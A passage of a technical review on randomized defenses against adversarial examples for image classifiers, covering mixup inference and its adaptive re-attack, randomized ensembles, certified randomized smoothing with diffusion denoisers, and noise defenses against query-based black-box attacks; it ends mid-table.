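A mixup-trained network normally classifies each test picture as it is. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2020), in *Mixup Inference*, propose to blend at test time too, and so make use of the near-linear behavior that the training has produced. Their defense works as follows:

1. Classify the input x without blending, to get a predicted label.
2. Choose a label according to one of the two rules below, and pick a random clean picture x_s with that label from a stored set.
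3. Form the blend λx + (1 − λ)x_s and classify it.
4. Repeat with K partners and average the outputs.

Suppose the input is a clean picture x₀ plus a perturbation δ. The blend is then

λ(x₀ + δ) + (1 − λ)x_s = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)x_s] + λδ

The last term shows the first claimed effect, since mixing multiplies the perturbation by λ and so shrinks it. With λ = 0.6, a perturbation budget of 8/255 is effectively 4.8/255.

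The second comes from the term in brackets. The attacker computed δ for the surroundings of x₀, but mixing moves it to a point (1 − λ)‖x_s − x₀‖ away. On CIFAR-10, if two pictures typically differ by 0.35 per value, this distance is about 7.8, while the perturbation can be no longer than about 1.7. The defense moves the input more than four times as far as the attacker could, and a perturbation that depends on fine local detail may well stop working there.

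The two versions differ in which images they mix with the input. MI-PL ("predicted label") uses images with the label the network predicted for the input, while MI-OL ("other label") uses images with any other label.

When a network correctly classifies a clean picture of a cat, MI-PL blends it with another cat picture, and the prediction stays "cat". MI-OL blends it with a dog, then a ship, then a truck. With λ = 0.6, a perfectly linear network would give "cat" 60% each time. The other 40% would be spread over the nine other labels across the draws, so "cat" would still be the top prediction, but by a smaller margin than before mixing.

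When an input is adversarial, the predicted label is wrong, so MI-PL unhelpfully blends in genuine pictures of the wrong class. MI-OL excludes that class and sometimes blends in pictures of the true one. MI-PL can still help detect adversarial examples, because confidence in the predicted label should stay high for a clean picture and fall for an adversarial one. Pang and colleagues' code also includes a combined version, which uses MI-PL to decide whether an input is adversarial.

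### When blending should help

The argument assumes that the network is nearly linear over long distances and that the perturbation exploits its irregular behavior over short ones. These assumptions make it possible to work out how much of the attack the blending has to undo.

Take a network that gives each clean picture's true class a probability of 1 and is exactly linear between clean pictures. Let the attack lower the true class by g and raise the attacker's class by the same amount. After blending, let the average effect be g′. With L classes, the average probabilities are:

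| | True class | Attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 1 − g | g |
| MI-PL | λ − g′ | 1 − λ + g′ |
| MI-OL | λ + (1 − λ)/(L − 1) − g′ | g′ |

MI-PL improves on the plain network only if g − g′ is greater than 1 − λ, since the blending takes that much from the true class and gives it to the wrong one. MI-OL lowers the attacker's class whenever g′ is smaller than g. It raises the true class if

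g − g′ > (1 − λ)(L − 2)/(L − 1)

With λ = 0.6 and ten classes, the thresholds are 0.40 for MI-PL and 0.36 for MI-OL.

To restore the right answer, the true class must also have the highest score, which requires g′ below 0.1 with MI-PL and below 0.32 with MI-OL. If the attack had g = 0.9 and its effect shrank in proportion to the perturbation, g′ would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and both versions would still give the wrong answer.

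Shrinking the perturbation is therefore not enough, because blending also scales down the picture's own evidence by the same factor. With a linear score, if the true class leads by m and the attack can reduce that lead by a, blending scales these to λm and λa, so the attack still succeeds whenever a is greater than m. Most of the protection has to come from moving the input to a place where the perturbation no longer works. This could plausibly work if the attacker computed δ on the unblended picture, but an attacker who knows about the blending will compute it on the blends.

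### The original evaluation

Pang and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, using PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. Their code runs ten PGD steps by default and supports targeted and untargeted attacks. It also includes other random defenses for comparison: Gaussian noise, rotation, and versions of Xie and colleagues' random resizing and Guo and colleagues' transformations.

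*Mixup Inference* tested the defense on two kinds of network. One was trained with ordinary mixup, and MI-OL used λ = 0.5 for it. The other was trained with interpolated adversarial training, which combines mixup with adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and MI-OL used λ = 0.6 for it. The paper reports that the defense made networks trained with mixup and its variants more robust on both datasets.

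Most results in the body of the paper assume an oblivious attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the main figures for the stronger network on CIFAR-10. The network kept 42.5% accuracy under untargeted attack without the defense, and MI-OL raised this to 63.4% when the attacker was oblivious.

The paper also included an adaptive attack, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. The main text describes the attack as averaging several adversarial examples that PGD computes for the same image. The appendix describes a single PGD attack that estimates its gradient from several blends. The second method is better, but Tramèr and colleagues found the first in the source code. The published command for this attack runs it with between 1 and 30 samples.

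Averaging finished perturbations is a poor way to combine them. Each comes from an attack that does not work well against the defense, and Tramèr and colleagues saw little reason for their average to do much better. Averaging may also leave part of the allowed change unused. Suppose six of ten perturbations raise a pixel by 8 brightness levels and four lower it by 8. Their average raises it by only 1.6. An attacker who instead averages the gradients and then takes the sign moves the pixel by the full step size at each iteration, and can reach the full 8 levels.

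The small gap between 57% and 63.4% was a warning sign because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, an attack designed for a defense should almost always do much better than one that ignores it.

### The re-test

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defense, including the blending. If z stands for the network's logits, the defended system computes

ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ z( λx + (1 − λ)sₖ )

where the sₖ are the partner pictures. The input enters each blend multiplied by λ, so the derivative of the blending step is simply λ. No part of this formula calls for BPDA.

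Tramèr and colleagues tested only the MI-OL version, on its designers' advice, and used the designers' code. The attack ran PGD for 50 steps of 1/255 at the original budget of 8/255. At each step it drew as many new partner images as the defense used, which Tramèr and colleagues give as 15 for MI-OL, and followed the gradient of the loss through the averaged logits.

| CIFAR-10, interpolated adversarial training | Accuracy |
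|---|---|
| Without mixup inference | 42.5% |
| With MI-OL, oblivious attack | 63.4% |
| With MI-OL, original adaptive attack | about 57% |
| With MI-OL, attack through the blending | 43.9% |

Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the adversarially trained network achieved by itself, so only 1.4 points of the 21-point gain were left. Tramèr and colleagues expected more steps or repeated attacks to lower accuracy further, but did not try them because each step took a lot of computation.

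They remark that they did not need EOT, but this is partly a matter of terminology. The defense already averages over 15 random partners, and a gradient taken through that average does much of what EOT would do. They leave it as an exercise to find out whether averaging over more draws would strengthen the attack.

The result also fits the linear argument above. Once the attacker computes the perturbation on blends, moving the input by blending no longer offers much protection. Blending still shrinks the perturbation, but it dilutes the original image by the same factor.

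The re-test did not cover the network with mixup training alone. The same attack would probably reduce that network's accuracy to nearly zero, since a ten-step attack with half the budget reduced a mixup-trained ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.4%.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive evaluations

Mixup inference was one of 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues selected from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Pang was first author on three of the 13 papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to cover different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but they made the selection before attacking any of them and reported every result.

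Tramèr and colleagues found all 13 defenses weaker than their designers had claimed. Athalye and colleagues had found much the same in their study of ICLR 2018 defenses, but only about a third of those defenses had faced adaptive attacks in their original papers. Nearly all of the 13 had, but the attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues improved on those attacks without new techniques.

Five results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031, show the range:

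| Defense | Accuracy before | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | about 57% | 43.9% |

The defense most comparable to mixup inference is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in again, much like the total variation defense of Guo and colleagues. Its designers used BPDA and restarted the attack several times, but did not average over the random deletions within each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%, so ME-Net made it less robust, which mixup inference did not do.

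The new attacks had several themes in common:

- Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing. This is the only theme that Tramèr and colleagues assign to mixup inference.
- Find the part that matters. One defense combined four scores to choose a class, but three of them hardly varied between classes. Attacking the fourth reduced accuracy below 5%.
- Choose an objective that suits the defense. A detector that checked how logits respond to noise had claimed to catch 71% of attacks. It caught none after the attacker copied the logits of a clean picture from another class and allowed for the noise.
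- Use a loss that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success. Another defense had one detector for each class, and its designers' attack could raise all the detectors' scores equally without changing the answer.
- Try other ways of optimizing. Against k-Winners-Take-All, whose gradients are valid only in tiny regions, the successful attack averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the picture.
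- Use a strong attack in adversarial training too. ME-Net probably lost robustness because its training attack was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend simplicity above all. Their attack on mixup inference was simpler than the original one, which produced many perturbations and had to combine them. They also contacted the designers of all 13 defenses, who acknowledged in 12 cases that the attacks worked and in the other did not reply to the first message. Pang's team was probably among the 12, since it had been in touch about which version to test.

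### Whether adaptive attacks need a human

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate every defense, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They had some evidence from AutoAttack, which its creators had tried on four of the 13 defenses. On two of those four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-designed attacks broke the defense completely.

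Their argument is sound for a fixed tool but applies less well to an AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had some success at this, and in 2026 agents in *Claudini* designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Mixup inference suggests that an agent that attacks defenses should have the code as well as the paper, since only the code showed which adaptive attack the defense's designers had run. Carlini and colleagues found that giving their early agents a defense's paper in addition to its code did not help, and sometimes made the attacks worse. They attribute this to the agents getting stuck before they could use the description.

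## What randomness adds, and when it comes with a proof

Most of the attacks that broke randomized defenses averaged gradients over many random draws. Gao and colleagues found that this averaging was unnecessary for most of the defenses they checked.

### Too little randomness to stop PGD

Their first test was a classifier that rotates each picture by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, allowing 50 gradient computations per picture. Attacks using ten steps with five draws each and attacks using 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded on 100% of the pictures when untargeted and 99% when targeted.

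They then reran published attacks on five defenses, using a single random draw per step and otherwise changing only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
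| k-Winners-Take-All | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on the logits' response to noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The fourth row fits the argument poorly, because k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic and the earlier attack on it averaged over nearby points, not over draws.

Plain PGD works here because its many small steps already average over the random draws. If a single draw gives the right sign for a pixel 60% of the time, then over 100 steps the pixel moves the right way about 60 times and the wrong way about 40 times, a net gain of about 20 steps. PGD made no progress in the earlier two-pixel example because the signs were split exactly evenly, which happens in few real defenses.

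Averaging over random draws begins to help the attacker when the draws differ more. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each, and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, which takes the same amount of computation. Gao and colleagues therefore still recommend EOT for strong evaluations, but advise attackers to tune the standard attack first. If the tuned attack succeeds without averaging, the randomness was little obstacle.

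### Training away the obstacle

A defense with more randomness runs into another problem. An ordinary network misclassifies heavily transformed pictures, so the designer trains it on such pictures until it gives the same answer whatever the draw. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance:

F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every θ

where F is the network's label. If the equation holds exactly, the network gives the same answers with the defense as without it, and the attacker can ignore the defense.

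In the two-pixel picture, swapping the pixels changed the gradient of the score 3x₁ − x₂ from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). Swapping does not change the score x₁ + x₂, whose gradient is (1, 1) in every draw, so an attacker can learn the gradient from one draw. Averaging the system's outputs produces this same score, since the average of 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁ is x₁ + x₂. A system that combines many draws can therefore be invariant even if its network is not.

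Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a one-dimensional problem. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the input x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², which shifts the inputs by 1 on average. Retraining moves the decision boundary by the same amount, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness.

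Their formulas give the following values when σ = 1 and the attacker may move x by 0.5:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defense, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defense, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defense, retrained, with vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The defense raises this share at first, but the gain disappears as clean accuracy recovers. Their theorem states that in this setting robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. The third column shows that the defended classifier never gets more inputs right under attack than the undefended one. The defense appeared to add robustness because the defended classifier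 got easily attacked inputs wrong even before the attack, which excluded them from the last column.

For real networks the evidence is experimental. Gao and colleagues tested up to six of BaRT's transforms on Imagenette, with a majority vote over 500 draws, before and after training the network on transformed pictures. Training raised clean accuracy to above 90% and the attack's success rate to close to 100%. The pattern was the same with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before this training, but were much more effective after it.

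Tramèr and colleagues had concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to include it. Gao and colleagues suggest one such reason. A designer could divide the task into independent parts, so that a perturbation that fools one does not fool the others.

### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

Game theory formalizes this idea. The defender first publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each. The attacker studies them and commits to a perturbation, and then the defender draws a classifier at random. If the attacker could act after the draw, a random mixture would do no better than the average of its members.

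Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly. Within the attacker's budget, one perturbation fools the first and another fools the second, but none fools both. The attacker can beat either classifier alone, but if the defender chooses between them with a fair coin toss, every attack fails at least half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses this example to motivate randomness, then studies games in which the attacker may also randomize.

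Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better against attack. The proof assumes two classes, an attacker who does not randomize, and a small penalty on the attacker, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving every input toward the decision boundary, and the game can reach a state where neither side can improve. With the penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because each side always has a reason to change its strategy in response to the other.

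The proof constructs the better mixture from a classifier h₁ and the classifier h₂ that does best against the best attack on h₁. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If α is large enough, the mixture has a lower penalized risk than h₁, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out how much a mixture gains when the attacker pays no penalty. Here risk means the error rate under the best possible attack:

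risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

The gap is named after a coin game in which each player tries to outguess the other. For a single picture, it is the probability of drawing a classifier that some perturbation can fool, minus the highest probability that any one perturbation fools the classifier drawn. In the coin-toss example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

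Suppose two classifiers have risks of 30% and 40%, and the defender picks between them with equal probability. The average risk is 35%, so the mixture beats the better classifier only if the average gap exceeds five points. If 20% of pictures are like the coin-toss example and the gap is zero on the rest, the average gap is ten points and the mixture's risk is 25%. If one perturbation always fools both classifiers whenever both are vulnerable, the gap is zero and the defender should use the better classifier.

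Even when a mixture has a large gap, a deterministic classifier outside the original set may match or beat it. With two classes, a random classifier is defined by p(x), its probability of answering "class 1" on input x. A deterministic version answers "class 1" whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the risk of these versions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is no higher than the random classifier's risk, so at least one threshold must do as well or better.

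In one of their examples, no straight-line boundary has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two lines has a risk of 1/4. A deterministic classifier with a bent boundary can match that by assigning a point to class 1 if either line does, or only if both do. With two classes, randomness can make up for classifiers that are too simple, but a sufficiently rich deterministic classifier does not need it.

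The argument fails with three or more classes. In a counterexample, one picture from each of three classes sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move a picture just far enough to reach the midpoint of an adjoining side. A picture at a midpoint could have come from either of two classes, and a deterministic classifier must choose one. It can protect at most one corner, by choosing that corner's class at both adjoining midpoints. The attacker then succeeds on the other two, so the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two classes by coin toss at every midpoint has a risk of 1/2.

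Image classifiers usually have many classes, so the possibility matters in principle. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study the multiclass case and conclude that randomness can be crucial to robustness. These results concern the average error on one try, and randomness is a poor defense against an attacker who tries repeatedly.

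*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning a randomized classifier into a deterministic one, which is to fix several random draws in advance and take a majority vote over them. If the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations, the deterministic classifier's error under attack is very likely to be closely related to the original's. But the method needs a clear majority of votes for the right answer, and in the triangle example the right answer gets only half.

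### The attack on random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, boosted adversarial training, on their proof. They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples computed against the first. The defense used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the defense had 55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for the first network alone.

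*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the evaluation was flawed because it attacked the average loss. The evaluation had looked careful because, with only two networks, the attack could compute this average exactly, without random sampling. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that PGD on the expected loss amounts to an attack on an average classifier that the defense may never use. Such an attack can fail to fool any member of the ensemble, even when a perturbation that fools one of them exists. The averaged attack in the two-pixel example had the same flaw at a margin of 0.3.

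Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks in turn, starting with the one the defense uses most. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and pushes the current perturbation toward it. It keeps the change only if the expected accuracy, meaning the share of draws that give the right answer, does not rise.

| Dataset and network | Budget | One adversarially trained network | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
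|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 8/255 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ensemble is weaker than the single network in every row. Running PGD with ten random restarts and keeping the result with the highest loss did not reveal this weakness. It left the ResNet-20 ensemble with 63.0% accuracy, slightly more than a single run did, because a higher expected loss does not always mean more wrong answers.

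The ResNet-20 result suggests that the matching penny gap was practically zero. The tuned ensemble used its robust network about 90% of the time. If the second network keeps almost no accuracy under attack, the ensemble's average accuracy is about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%, close to the 40.7% under ARC. Adding the second network therefore brought no benefit and lowered accuracy whenever the defense drew it.

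Networks trained to have different weaknesses did no better. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three such networks, each of which kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations computed against the others. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD and 14.9% under ARC. If every perturbation could fool only one network, accuracy would have stayed near 67%. Perturbations that fool several networks at once must therefore be common, even though ordinary transfer tests do not reveal them.

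These results show that the training method did not produce networks with the required property. They do not refute the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes ideal responses and a penalized attacker. Dbouk and Shanbhag later derived conditions under which such ensembles are useful and proposed a new training method based on them (*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2023).

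### Randomized smoothing

One use of randomness comes with a proof that covers every attack of limited size. Lécuyer and colleagues first used it to certify ImageNet classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the method can guarantee. The defense adds Gaussian noise η to the picture and asks which label the base classifier f gives most often:

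g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, since each picture has one most likely label. The system uses random sampling only to estimate the label probabilities, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The guarantee does not depend on keeping anything secret from the attacker.

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class. If p_A is above 1/2, the label of g stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

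R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is 1.16. If p_A is only 0.6, R shrinks to 0.13.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points, and a share p_A of the cloud lies in the region where the base classifier gives the right label. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud, and the attack succeeds if less than half of the shifted cloud lies in that region. Proving the bound therefore requires finding the worst-case region, the one whose share of the cloud falls most after the shift.

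That region has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the wrong answers on the side toward which the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. Only the distance along δ now matters, and along that line the cloud follows an ordinary normal distribution. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the center. After the shift, the share of right answers is at least

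Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 could reduce the share from 99% to Φ(2.326 − 2), or 63%. At a length of 1.16 it could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so the guarantee holds whether or not the network has useful gradients or anyone has found the right attack. The bound is also tight, because for every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version changes its label.

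Training f on noisy pictures makes it more invariant to the noise, which raises p_A and so enlarges the certified radius. This invariance can increase robustness, despite the trade-off between the two, because the network has to give the same label on nearly all of the cloud of noisy copies around x, and that cloud overlaps heavily with the one around a slightly perturbed picture. A network that ignores pixel swaps, by contrast, can still react to a tiny change in brightness. Gao and colleagues' proof of the trade-off used a linear classifier, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. For a deep network with an irregular boundary, the vote can change the predictions substantially.

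### What a certificate costs

To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label. They then classify 100,000 more and compute a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above 1/2, the system abstains.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p_A is only 0.001^(1/n). The largest possible radius is then about 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

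With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certifying one picture took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, and the system had 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by using a perturbation slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to a tie.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet pictures and chose the best of their noise levels for each radius.

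| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has about 76%.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognize noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that this normally rules out using an existing classifier without first training it on noise. Denoised smoothing avoids that training by cleaning each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate stays valid because the theorem allows any base classifier f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

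Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover pictures from noisy versions of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls as the step number t rises and the noise grows. To match the noise in smoothing, the defense picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t. If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α_t is 0.8.

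A diffusion model usually generates a picture over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues run it for only one step per noisy copy and use its estimate of the clean picture. Using one step was faster and gave the classifier higher accuracy. They suggest that further steps only lose information, since each adds fresh noise and makes the model fill in details by guesswork.

| Radius on ImageNet | Diffusion denoiser | Best earlier result in their table |
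|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

The method gained 14 points at a radius of 0.5 but lost 10 at a radius of 3. An earlier method is slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2 in Carlini and colleagues' table, although they write that theirs beats earlier methods at radii up to 2. Part of the gain at small radii probably comes from the classifier, a large model with 88.6% clean accuracy, trained on extra data that most of the earlier methods did not use.

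The ImageNet result required no new training, but the certificates still took a lot of computation. Each needed 10,000 noisy copies of the image, and Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Even if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, one certificate takes about eight minutes on an A100 GPU.

Later research has tried to improve accuracy and reduce computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a denoiser that runs for many steps and adapts to the image. It treats each step as a noisy release of information about the input and adds up the total with tools from differential privacy. One way of guiding the denoiser improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

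In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each picture. An attacker might alter the picture to change which level is chosen, so the paper also smooths the network that picks the level and certifies its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the second smoothed network added about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction.

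*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the sampling by calculating how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network near the picture. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast. The approximation deserves scrutiny because the original certificate needed no assumption about how the network behaves.

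*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by scaling up networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change, which gives a certificate with no chance of error. The paper objects that smoothing's error rate, typically below 0.1%, is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because with 100,000 samples, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. A stronger objection is that smoothing requires thousands of network runs per picture.

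### How small a certified change is

The certificate limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while most of the attacks described earlier limit the change to each value. On large pictures the two differ enormously. The square root of the number of values in a 224-by-224 color picture is 388, so changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length

388 · 4/255 ≈ 6.1

which is about 12 times the certified radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only a third of a brightness step. To certify a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6. The typical noise in each value would then be larger than the whole range from black to white.

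Gao and colleagues' attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers succeeded 40.3% of the time. This does not conflict with the theorem, because their ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 12.2, larger than the radii the theorem certifies. A smoothed classifier therefore still needs ordinary attack tests when the threat is an ℓ∞ attack of that size.

The mismatch is smaller on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, which is within a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius after fine-tuning the classifier, which guarantees the same accuracy against every ℓ∞ attack up to 2/255. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a distance of 1.74, which is beyond the radius of 1.0 at which they certified only 35.5%.

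A small certified radius also does not cover changes such as a bright patch or a rotated image. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

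## Attackers who can only query or transfer

White-box attacks have broken most randomized defenses that lack a proof of robustness. But many companies keep their model weights secret and let outsiders only submit images and see the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes attacks without access to the model's internals as likely to be more common in real applications.

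The case for random defenses is much stronger against attackers who can only query the model. A white-box attacker gets the derivatives for all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture from one backward pass, while a query attacker gets one answer per query and has to estimate the gradient from many answers. A little noise can disrupt that estimate without changing many predicted labels. Because few labels change, the defense needs no retraining and only one forward pass per picture.

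### Estimating a gradient from answers

A score-based query attack uses the class scores that the target returns. The attacker computes the margin f(x), the true class's score minus the highest other score, and has succeeded once it drops below zero. To find out how to lower it, the attacker picks a random direction u, asks for the scores of x and x + μu, and computes

g = (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ · u

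This is a finite difference, the change in the margin divided by the size of the step. The average of g over many directions approximates the gradient, which the attacker can use to take ordinary PGD steps. NES, a standard attack, works this way. Search attacks such as Square Attack need only the sign of the difference, because they keep a change if it lowers the margin.

Both kinds depend on small differences between answers. Suppose a picture has a margin of 2, and a step with μ = 0.001 typically changes it by 0.002. The attacker can easily measure that change if the target always returns the same answer for the same picture.

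### Adding noise to every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defense that adds fresh Gaussian noise νv to each query. The attacker's estimate becomes

g = (f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)) / μ · u

If f is linear and ν = 0.02, the defender's noise is 20 times the size of the attacker's step. It typically shifts each answer by 0.04 and the difference between two answers by √2 · 0.04, or 0.057, which is 28 times the 0.002 the attacker is trying to measure. An ordinary user whose picture has a margin of 2 will not notice a shift of 0.04.

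The noise multiplies the variance of the difference by

1 + 2(ν/μ)²

so the attacker needs that many times more queries for an equally good estimate. The factor is 3 if the two noise levels are equal and 801 if the defender's is 20 times larger. Qin and colleagues prove a bound for more general functions that grows in much the same way, with (ν/μ + 0.71)². It is an upper bound on the queries needed, so it does not prove that an attacker must use that many.

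The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. When NES used μ = 0.01 against noise of the same size on CIFAR-10, nearly every attack succeeded. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even small noise neutralizes most query attacks, but Qin and colleagues object that this overestimates the defense because it leaves out the attacker's choice of μ. Larger steps also give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the starting point. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

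### An attacker who repeats each query

The other response is EOT, which here means sending each picture several times and averaging the answers. Qin and colleagues tested it with ν = 0.02, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, including repeats. The table shows the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, 10 repeats | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, 10 repeats |
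|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
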